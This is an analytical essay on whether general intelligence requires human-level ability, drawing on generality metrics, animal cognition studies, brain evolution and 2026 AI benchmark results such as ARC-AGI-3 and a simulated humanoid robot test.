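Suppose a Go program solves every Go problem of every difficulty from 0 to 10. On a test of Go problems alone, it has a capability of 10 and a spread of 0, so it is fully general. If it takes a mixed test in which one problem in ten at each difficulty is about Go, it solves 10 percent of the problems at every difficulty. Its capability falls to 1 and its spread rises to 3, even though the program hasn't changed.

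On the mixed test, the Go program also counts as more general than an agent that solves 80 percent of everything, because the program's spread is 3 and the agent's is 4. Spread measures how unevenly an agent succeeds, and a system that fails almost everything has fairly even results. A system that solves nothing has a spread of 0, so it counts as perfectly general.

Normalized generality removes part of the problem. The Go program and the 80 percent agent both get 0, and the rock gets no value because the calculation would divide zero by zero. But a tie between the Go program and an agent that solves most problems in every field is hardly better. The letter series had a similar problem. Several programs gave the same letter every time, and the one that always answered "a" had higher generality than the others only because "a" was the right answer to a few easy questions. A figure for generality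 therefore means little without the capability beside it, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues present the two as a pair.

Even the pair doesn't show which kinds of tasks an agent fails. The 20 percent of tasks that the strong and patchy agent fails might be scattered at random, which would make it broad but unreliable, or they might be all the tasks that involve language, which would be a serious gap in its range. The success curve would be the same in both cases. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave subjects out of the calculation because any way of dividing tasks into subjects is open to dispute, so their measure captures only how completely an agent covers the tasks below its limit. That is only part of what people usually mean by breadth.

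### Difficult for whom?

The measure also depends on the difficulty scale. If we reverse the scale in the table of imaginary agents, so that difficulty 10 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 10, the specialist in hard tasks and the idealized human swap places exactly: the specialist solves everything up to 6, and the human solves only what lies above 4. The order of difficulty for a machine can be nearly the reverse of the order for a person. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is trivial for a calculator but very hard for a person without paper. In a subtler example from Chollet, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they did worse than a very simple rule when researchers asked for the longest route instead.

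The iris data show the effect in a real experiment. The researchers took 419 programs that sort 150 flowers into three species and measured difficulty in two reasonable ways. One was the share of a flower's ten closest matches that belong to another species, and the other was the number of steps a decision tree needs to classify the flower. With the same programs and flowers, the correlation between generality and capability was −0.32 on the first scale and 0.11 on the second. On one scale, the most general program was a hybrid of a decision tree and a statistical classifier, while on the other it was a support vector machine, which is a quite different method.

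On a benchmark built from simple learning environments, basic learning programs were about as capable as the human participants and more general. This result may reflect the benchmark more than the people.

One way to define difficulty is to call a task difficult if most test takers fail it, and seven of the thirteen rows in the table use some version of this definition. An agent's generality then depends on who else took the test. Adding many copies of one strange program would change which tasks count as easy, and so change everyone's score. If the reference group is human, generality is again measured against humans, and a machine will look less general simply because different tasks are easy for it.

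Researchers could settle much of this with a better test. They would set difficulty in advance, based on the resources a task requires rather than on anyone's results, and draw tasks from many unrelated fields, including some trivial tasks and some that nobody can solve. They would then calculate generality on several reasonable difficulty scales. If the same agents scored as general on every scale, and also solved easy tasks in fields the test had left out, generality would look like a real property of those agents. If the ranking kept changing, as it did with the irises, the scores would mostly reflect the choice of scale.

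Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) built much of what such a test needs in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, several fields of knowledge, and complications such as length. A question about where someone will look for a marble that has been moved might be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for mathematics. The levels don't depend on how any group of people or machines performs. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with human ones.

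The separate scales help explain why difficulty is hard to define. Ten simple additions in one exercise are harder to get completely right than one addition, but they require no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and drew a success curve for each model on each scale. The ratings helped predict which individual questions a model would get right, and did so better than methods without such ratings, especially on new kinds of tasks. This is good evidence that the scales measure something real.

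But 18 scales give 18 capabilities, and the 2021 measure requires a single difficulty for each task. Combining the scales would require weights, which brings back the objection that no set of weights is the right one. A tester could avoid weights by finding the highest level a model reaches on all 18 scales and calling the model general up to that level. This would give a weak but broad model credit for its breadth. It would also assume that level 2 in logic is as demanding as level 2 in understanding other people, but having the same number doesn't make them equally demanding.

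## Did human generality need human-level ability? Evidence from animals and evolution

Humans alone can't show whether generality and human-level ability have to go together, but other animals and our extinct relatives may tell us more.

If generality requires human-level ability, every less able species, living or extinct, should have a fairly narrow set of skills. If the two merely happened to evolve together in humans, broad but weaker minds are possible, even if no species alive today has one. We might then find animals with some general ability well below our level, or signs that our extinct relatives had part of our range of skills.

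Another possibility is that a shared resource, such as brain size, increases both the range of an animal's abilities and their level. Range and level would then rise together in animals, even though generality required no particular level.

### General intelligence in other animals

Researchers look for general intelligence in animals in two ways. They give several tests to many members of one species and check whether the same individuals do well on all of them, or they compare species and check whether the same ones do best across tests. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed both kinds of study in *The evolution of general intelligence*. They call a common factor within a species g and one across species G.

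| Animals | Tests or measures | Common factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Mice and rats, many studies | Up to eight, such as mazes and telling odors apart | Usually; it typically explains 30–40% of the variation |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | Yes; 48% of the variation |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 | Yes |
| 106 chimpanzees and 105 children | 15 | No single factor in either species |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | Yes |
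| 24 groups of primates | 9 kinds of laboratory test | Yes; it predicted 85% of species rankings |
| 62 primate species | 5, including tool use and deception | Yes; 65% of the variation |
| 99 animals from 7 primate species | 17 | No |

The two chimpanzee results conflict. The negative one is hard to interpret, because the same analysis found no single factor in human children either. Burkart and colleagues also warn that animal samples are small, whereas psychologists needed data from thousands of people to reach near-agreement on the structure of human intelligence.

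An animal might also do well on every test because it is bold rather than clever. One team checked this in 43 mice with 21 measures of traits such as strength, speed and fear. General ability was unrelated to fear or physical fitness, although the better learners explored more.

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), a meta-analysis, finds only weak support for general intelligence in animals. The average of 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Two abilities with that correlation share only about 3 percent of their variation, compared with 45 percent for the French and English marks in Spearman's data.

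This finding is easier to reconcile with the mouse studies than it looks. Most of those studies estimate g with a method called principal component analysis. If every pair among $k$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component explains this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With six tests and a correlation of 0.185, the factor's share of the variation is (1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6, or 32 percent. Very weak correlations can therefore produce a factor that explains about a third of the variation. With 12 tests, the same correlation gives only 25 percent. The human figure is typically about 40 percent, often from longer sets of tests, so it probably reflects stronger correlations than a similar figure for mice would.

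Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". This is a strong objection to g, which describes only differences within a species. The same limit applies to the general factor that Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, looked for in pigeons.

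G is more relevant because it compares species averages, so an ability that all chimpanzees share can raise their score. Primate species that innovate more also tend to use more tools, learn more from one another and have larger brains. If a single capacity explains this pattern, it exists at many levels below ours, which would be evidence against the view that generality requires human-level ability.

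But the cleverest species might just have more specialized skills than the others. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they wouldn't expect a collection of specialized skills to track brain size, though more skills might well need more brain tissue. G also can't show whether a species that leads on all five measures could learn anything those measures don't cover.

### The same tests for children and apes

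Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared humans with apes in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, we should do better than apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. Their alternative, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that children start with special social skills and use them to learn what their group knows. If so, young children should do better than apes on social tasks but about as well on physical ones.

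The researchers built the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that took each participant three to five hours. In the physical tasks, participants tracked hidden rewards, compared quantities and used a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they copied a solution, followed someone's gaze or worked out what a person was trying to do. The children were two and a half years old and came from a German city. The chimpanzees averaged 10 years old and lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans averaged 6 and lived in a care center in Indonesia.

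| Group | Number | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | About 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | About 59% | 33–36% |

The percentages are useful mainly for comparing groups, because guessing could earn half or a third of the points on some tasks and none on others. Chimpanzees and children tied overall on the physical tasks but had different strengths. Chimpanzees were better at following a reward when its location changed, adding quantities and using the stick, while children did better on three of the four causality tasks. Children led on five of the six social tasks.

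These results are good evidence against a uniform human advantage at that age. They are weaker evidence about generality, because the battery mostly measures what participants can already do, not what they can learn. Two minds with equal scores can therefore differ greatly in generality. The average child did no better on the physical tasks than the average chimpanzee, but the child will probably learn arithmetic and chemistry later.

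The social tasks may also favor children, since a human experimenter tested every participant. An ape had to read the gestures of another species.

Results from other animals raise further doubts about how well the battery distinguishes the cognitive abilities of different species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens. The ravens performed much like adult apes on quantities, causality and all three kinds of social task, and had these skills by the time they were four months old.

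*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study of 37 parrots that often scored no better than chance, yet did about as well as chimpanzees on the social tasks. The chimpanzees' low social scores may therefore be weak evidence of how much they understand. These abilities may be similar across many species, or the test battery may be too coarse to detect the differences. Either way, the battery can't show at what level generality begins.

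### Is the human brain just a larger primate brain?

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has roughly three times as many neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives a count of about 86 billion neurons for humans and estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. It otherwise follows the same rules as other primate brains, with the mass expected for that many neurons and the expected proportion of them in the cerebral cortex.

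Some researchers think particular regions grew more than this account suggests. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. *A Brain for Speech* calls the question contentious and concludes that the prefrontal cortex grows along with other higher-order areas.

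If the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain, evolution may have increased both range and level by adding more of the same material. That would explain why the two rose together in our ancestors, but it wouldn't mean that a wide range requires the 86 billion neurons humans have.

Total neuron count is a poor guide to ability across different kinds of brain. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of specialized needs in sensing and movement. The elephant's cortex had only about 5.6 billion, compared with roughly 18 billion in ours. Ravens do well with far smaller brains, and Pika and colleagues note that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates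 with brains of the same size. A brain's ability evidently depends on its design, so the human combination of brain size with range and level of ability may be only one of many.

### How much of human range comes from culture?

No single person invented calculus, metalworking and written language. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from communities and networks that share information across generations. Herrmann and colleagues go further and predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

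Culture matters to other animals too. Burkart and colleagues write that chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without such tools do not.

If culture explains most of the difference between humans and apes, a broad but weak mind becomes more plausible. Such a mind could learn a wide range of skills from others even if it was poor at working things out alone. Human-level ability would also be partly a product of culture.

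Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with people, but apes raised this way don't acquire human technical skills. Something about human children lets them absorb far more of what is around them.

Learning from others need not depend on a special social skill. Burkart and colleagues report growing support for the idea that animals learn from one another mostly with general learning mechanisms. A young animal that watches an adult still has to practice by itself, so evolution may improve individual learning whenever it favors social learning. If so, the cultural and general-intelligence explanations are partly compatible.

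### A threshold or a gradual rise?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis bases an all-or-nothing view of general intelligence partly on the claim that the world is too large to fit inside any mind, so a mind has to work with simplified models. A physicist, a biologist and a diplomat use very different models, and nobody can know in advance what the next one will look like. Ruthenis concludes that an effective agent must be able to model anything.

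This seems too strong as a claim about living things. Mice and ravens survive in the same complicated world without understanding physics or diplomacy. The argument may still apply to a mind that has to act effectively almost everywhere.

When a commenter asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis predicted more variety among animal minds. For example, we might see octopuses carry out successful plans that we were fundamentally unable to understand. Ruthenis says that humans can in fact always work out why an animal's plan succeeds. But this is weak evidence for a threshold, because we should also be able to understand most of what other animals do if humans are simply far ahead on a gradual scale.

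In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi defend a gradual view. They argue that humans differ from other species because we can process more information and share it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* contrasts this view with "silver bullet" theories, which credit human intelligence to one new ability, such as social reasoning or tool use.

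A gradual increase in capacity can have sudden effects. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* gives the example of the pattern ABAB. An animal has to remember at least four items to recognize it, so one that can hold only three will always miss it. Being able to hold one more item would let the animal recognize a whole class of patterns. By the same reasoning, recognizing ABCABC takes six items. A steady rise in memory could therefore produce many separate jumps in what a species can learn, without any single step to general intelligence.

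Even if there is one decisive step, it could come below human level. Ruthenis mainly compares generality to Turing-completeness, and the commenter pointed out that extremely simple systems can be Turing-complete. If general intelligence has a similarly low threshold, minds far weaker than ours could be past it. Generality would require human-level ability only if the threshold were close to that level, and neither the animal studies nor the brain data show a threshold there.

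### The least intelligence that can start a civilization

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that humans are probably near the lowest intelligence at which a biological species could start a technological civilization. Culture can change within a few generations, much faster than brains evolve. Our ancestors' brains grew over roughly two million years, but people went from the first farms to space probes in about 12,000 years, or 0.6 percent of that time. Evolution had little time to make us much more intelligent after farming began, so the first species to build a civilization should still be close to the minimum.

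"Close" has to be a loose term here. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. They may have been intelligent enough to farm all along but lacked a suitable climate, a large enough population or enough accumulated knowledge.

If Bostrom is right, human level is roughly the point at which general intelligence first produced a civilization. A species with weaker general intelligence could have existed without building cities or writing books. Reaching human level would then be important in history, but general intelligence would not require it.

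If general minds weaker than ours existed, they must have been useful at the time, because natural selection can't build a brain that uses so much energy for benefits that come a million years later. *A Brain for Speech* reports that brain size and neuron number increased gradually along the human lineage. The intermediate brains presumably improved toolmaking, hunting or cooperation enough to make up for the energy they used. Their owners are good candidates for having had general minds weaker than ours, though the extra brain tissue might instead have supported a few specialized skills.

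*Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of only about 380 cubic centimeters, which is small even for a chimpanzee. Yet according to the encyclopedia article *Evolution of human intelligence*, it apparently made tools as sophisticated as those of *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about three times as large. If that is right, a very small brain was enough for at least one demanding skill, but we can't tell from stone tools alone how many other things their makers could learn.

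### What would settle the question?

One could show that generality doesn't require human-level ability with a single clear example of a mind that can learn many unrelated skills it was not built for, but stays worse than an ordinary adult at nearly all of them even after long training.

To look for such a mind among animals, researchers would have to teach them, not just test what they can already do. They could train adult animals on unfamiliar tasks from many fields, with easy and hard versions of each, and record where learning stops. An animal that learned the easy version of almost every task would be broad but weak, while one that mastered a few fields and made no progress in the rest would be narrow. Capability and generality scores like those of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could help describe the results, as long as researchers also reported which fields each animal failed in.

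Even if no animal passed, that would not prove that generality requires human-level ability, since the right species might be extinct or might never have evolved. To prove it, researchers would need to find out what allows humans to learn across so many fields and then see what happens as they weaken it. If the range of learnable skills shrank gradually, the gradual view would be right. If learning collapsed in many unrelated fields at once, there would be a threshold. If that threshold lay just below ordinary adult ability, generality and human level would be linked, at least in minds built like ours. Nobody could ethically run this experiment on people, but researchers can already weaken artificial systems, or train many versions of different strengths, and test what each can learn.

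## What current AI systems show

For decades, AI developers have built systems of very different strengths and ranges. These systems show that AI can be far above human level without being general. It is harder to settle whether a system can be general without reaching human level, because researchers disagree about whether the first large language models could learn broadly or had mostly memorized a great deal.

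### Far above human level in one domain

Narrow AI systems have existed for decades. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections, recommended treatments and did nothing else. Later examples include Deep Blue, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish. Willison (2026) posted a passage pointing out that such landmark systems, from the first neural networks to AlphaFold, were each trained for a particular purpose.

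Chess and Go programs show that a system can exceed human level at a task without having general intelligence. People have studied both games for centuries, yet programs with no other abilities beat the best human players. AlphaFold is a weaker example, because people have no natural skill at working out a protein's shape from its sequence, so a program doesn't have to be very good at it to be "superhuman".

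These successes don't show that a narrow system could reach a superhuman level in every domain. Chess has fixed rules and a clear outcome, and nothing outside the board matters. A trial lawyer needs to know about medicine one week and bridge construction the next, and must also judge whether a witness is lying. A superhuman AI lawyer might therefore need general intelligence.

### The case that early language models were general

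In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models such as ChatGPT already had the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. Later computers did the same thing far better, so in this comparison generality came before high performance.

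The essay lists five ways the models were general. They covered almost any topic, performed many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, worked in dozens of languages, and followed new instructions. The last matters most, because a user can make up a task, describe it in a sentence and get an answer without further training, while a system trained on fifty tasks is confined to tasks its engineers thought of. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. One example in the essay is finding "equiantonyms", or opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate".

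Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. The models also passed law and medical exams without being fit to practice either profession, partly because developers often tune a model to the exact types of question on the test.

Agüera y Arcas's other argument is about next-word prediction. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. A model has to add to predict what follows the word "Total" on a receipt that lists three prices, and it needs some chemistry to predict the next line of a chemistry textbook. Someone who predicted all text perfectly would have to know or work out nearly everything that people write about.

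The weak point of the argument is that no real model predicts perfectly. Suppose only one word in a hundred requires reasoning. A model that never reasons could still predict the other 99 as well as possible, and its overall score would look excellent. Training also pushes the model to get the hundredth word right, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether it does so by adding up the prices on a receipt or by having seen many similar receipts.

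### The case that they had memorized patterns

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that ChatGPT was more general than earlier AI, but calls it "a reasonable guess" that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. GPT-5 could recite from far more textbooks, perhaps because it had memorized a vast number of shallow patterns, whereas a child completes similar tasks with fewer and deeper mental procedures.

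Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what was missing. More computing power might have been enough, as a larger brain may have been for our ancestors. Or the algorithms might have lacked an important part of general intelligence and compensated with huge amounts of practice. In that case, the field needed one new idea, or perhaps four.

Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed in 2026, has a similar doubt. He thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power to answer a simple query. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

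This is a fair criticism of how efficiently the models learned in training, but it is too strict as a test of generality, because people would fail it too. It also confuses learning during training with learning a new task afterward. A model might need trillions of words to become general and then pick up a new task from three examples. The second kind of learning is the one that matters for generality, and the amount of text a model was trained on is weak evidence about it either way.

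### A test that could tell them apart

The two readings predict different results on unfamiliar tasks. A model that relies on memorized patterns should do worse as tasks become less like its training data, and practice on an unfamiliar task should help it little. A model with a general ability to learn should handle such tasks and improve with practice about as fast as people do.

Keeping the questions secret is a necessary first step. Each ARC puzzle shows a few examples of a colored grid being transformed, and the solver has to work out the rule. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers report top scores only on puzzles they haven't published. People find the puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private set of the first version, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version.

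Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of puzzles of the same type. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner scored 91.25 percent on the second version of the test with a system built for the competition. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard, though it is tiny for a language model and nobody would call it general. A test of general intelligence therefore needs new kinds of tasks as well as new questions.

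The third version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, came close to such a test because it replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. The leading models that spring failed almost completely. ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. Results ARC Prize published that autumn show a split among newer models.

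| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small does about as well as people on the first set of puzzles but scores almost zero on games that people can also solve. We would expect this from a model whose skill at grid puzzles mostly doesn't transfer to other tasks. The three models at the bottom of the table don't show this pattern, at least on these tests.

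The models of 2023 could attempt a huge range of tasks, including some nobody had planned for, so they were broad in a way no earlier AI had been. In-context learning is some evidence that they could also learn. But most of their successes were on tasks that resemble something on the internet, and a model that fails a new kind of puzzle may lack generality or may only lack skill. These early models were probably somewhat general and clearly weak, but nobody has measured how general they were.

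### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

By late 2026 the best models were no longer weak overall. AGI Society collected many of the scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the table adds two from other tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
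| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office assignments | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing computer commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Control a simulated humanoid robot | 46.1 out of 100 |
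| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

We can't conclude from these percentages alone that Astra is far above human level at mathematics and below it at office work, because each test has its own difficulty. Hardly any human could score 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra is clearly superhuman on that test against most human comparison groups. But we can't tell whether its 41.4 percent on AutomationBench is good or bad without results from office workers on the same tasks.

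Long tasks also make a model look worse than it is at each step. If a workflow has ten steps and a model gets each one right 91.5 percent of the time, it completes the whole workflow only 0.915¹⁰, or 41 percent, of the time. At 63 percent per step, it would complete just 1 percent. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig noted this for arithmetic with long numbers. A similar effect may explain part of the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, where a player must work out the rules, the goal and a plan.

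In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Test scores might miss this unevenness. This is one commentator's judgment, though most of the user feedback he gathered was also negative. If he is right, the model struggles with something nearly every human assistant can do.

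Some experienced users are less impressed by what current systems do well. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. However, one user's experience is a small sample, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model had already helped solve open problems in mathematics.

### Why one model has two scores

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model run with different software. A game takes many moves, and Astra reasons at length before each one. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the software discards that reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The alternative, a provider adapter, preserves the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

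In the standard setup, Astra keeps only its notes from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning effort and 38.6 percent at medium effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4 percent at both settings. Extra reasoning evidently made a large difference only when the model had to keep reconstructing its earlier thoughts.

Other models show the same effect.

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
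|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The choice of software even changes which model leads. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, as Faisal reports, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a sensible rule from Chollet that testers may not use software containing knowledge about the benchmark, but may use general settings available to any customer if they report them along with the cost.

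The higher scores count under that rule. They are also the better comparison with people, who don't forget their own reasoning after each move. The lower scores are still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Neither set of scores measures the model alone, because a model always plays through some software.

Astra's play is good evidence against the view that it only repeats memorized patterns. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track what was happening. A system that needs fewer moves than most people to master a new game is learning, however it was trained. But the evidence covers one family of games, whose format had been public for six months. A purpose-built system scored 72.56 percent in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, so a good score there doesn't require much breadth.

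### A language model with a body

Robot control is a better test of breadth because it is so different from writing text. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and two three-fingered hands. The models wrote and ran code to move it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

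GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in the way.

In 90 attempts, the nine models put a total of five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong attributes much of this to difficulty with grasping. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. When the testers added a fragile dish and warned the models about it, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

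Any adult can load a washing machine, so this looks like performance far below human level in a domain where the model has at least some ability. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because an adult uses hands that have had decades of practice, and might do no better than Astra if they had to control a robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong also describes a separate experiment in which better control software, with the same model, raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10 and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

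Language models have nevertheless begun to beat specialized systems at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index, and language models rank first and second on it, ahead of every system designed only to control robots. Like the success of AlphaGo's successors, this doesn't refute Voss's view that generality reduces skill, since the language models had far more training. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved by any of these systems.

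### Several models are not one model

GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 points on the humanoid test, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Citing the older model's mathematics score alongside the newer model's humanoid score, as if one model had earned both, describes a system that nobody has tested.

The mistake is easier to make with famous achievements. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026, including OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, Claude's work on a central conjecture in computer science, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. They reasonably use the list to show what could soon become cheap, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the range of one machine. AGI Society makes the same point by noting that an unreleased OpenAI model found the fluid-flow proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it.

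Generality is a property of a single system, so measuring it requires giving the same system all the tests. Combining the best results of many models is like giving one imaginary person the skills of the best surgeon, the best translator and the best roofer. The combined results describe what the AI industry can do, which may be what an economist wants to know.

### A general factor across models

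Researchers can look for a g factor in machines by giving many models the same tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, looks for one in the published scores of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores are missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

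Models that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others. A single factor explained 90 percent of the variation in scores across the five tests, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained about 66 percent.

Part of the 90 percent arises because newer models score higher across the tests. Krakauer removed this effect by predicting each model's score from its release date and analyzing only the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71. With five tests, that implies a single factor accounting for about (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 77 percent of the variance, which matches the full analysis.

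The "fall" in the title refers to a decline over time.

| Period of release | Models | Tests | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all started by making models larger and training them on more data, then began to specialize in reasoning, programming or tool use. That is plausible, but seven models are very few, and four models on four tests are too few for any significance test. None of the analyses large enough to check found a statistically significant second factor.

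Krakauer's conclusion that models trade off one skill against another needs even more caution. It rests on the finding that most of the correlations left after subtracting the general factor were negative, but the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. When all five tests count about equally toward the factor, the remainders of a model's five scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is high on one test must be low on others. The average correlation among five such remainders is −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 even if there is no trade-off between skills, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Which pairs stay positively correlated may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59 after the subtraction.

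A general factor across AI models, like g in people, describes only how they differ from one another. Even if it accounted for all of those differences, it wouldn't show that any of the models is general. Two invented groups of three models illustrate this.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group, model 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Weak group, model 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Weak group, model 3 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
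| Strong group, model 1 | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Strong group, model 2 | 95% | 96% | 94% |
| Strong group, model 3 | 94% | 95% | 96% |

All three models in the weak group fail nearly every question, but every correlation is 1 and one factor explains all the variation in their scores. The three models in the strong group do well at everything, even though their correlations are all −0.5. A researcher who looked only at the factor would mistake the weak group for the general one.

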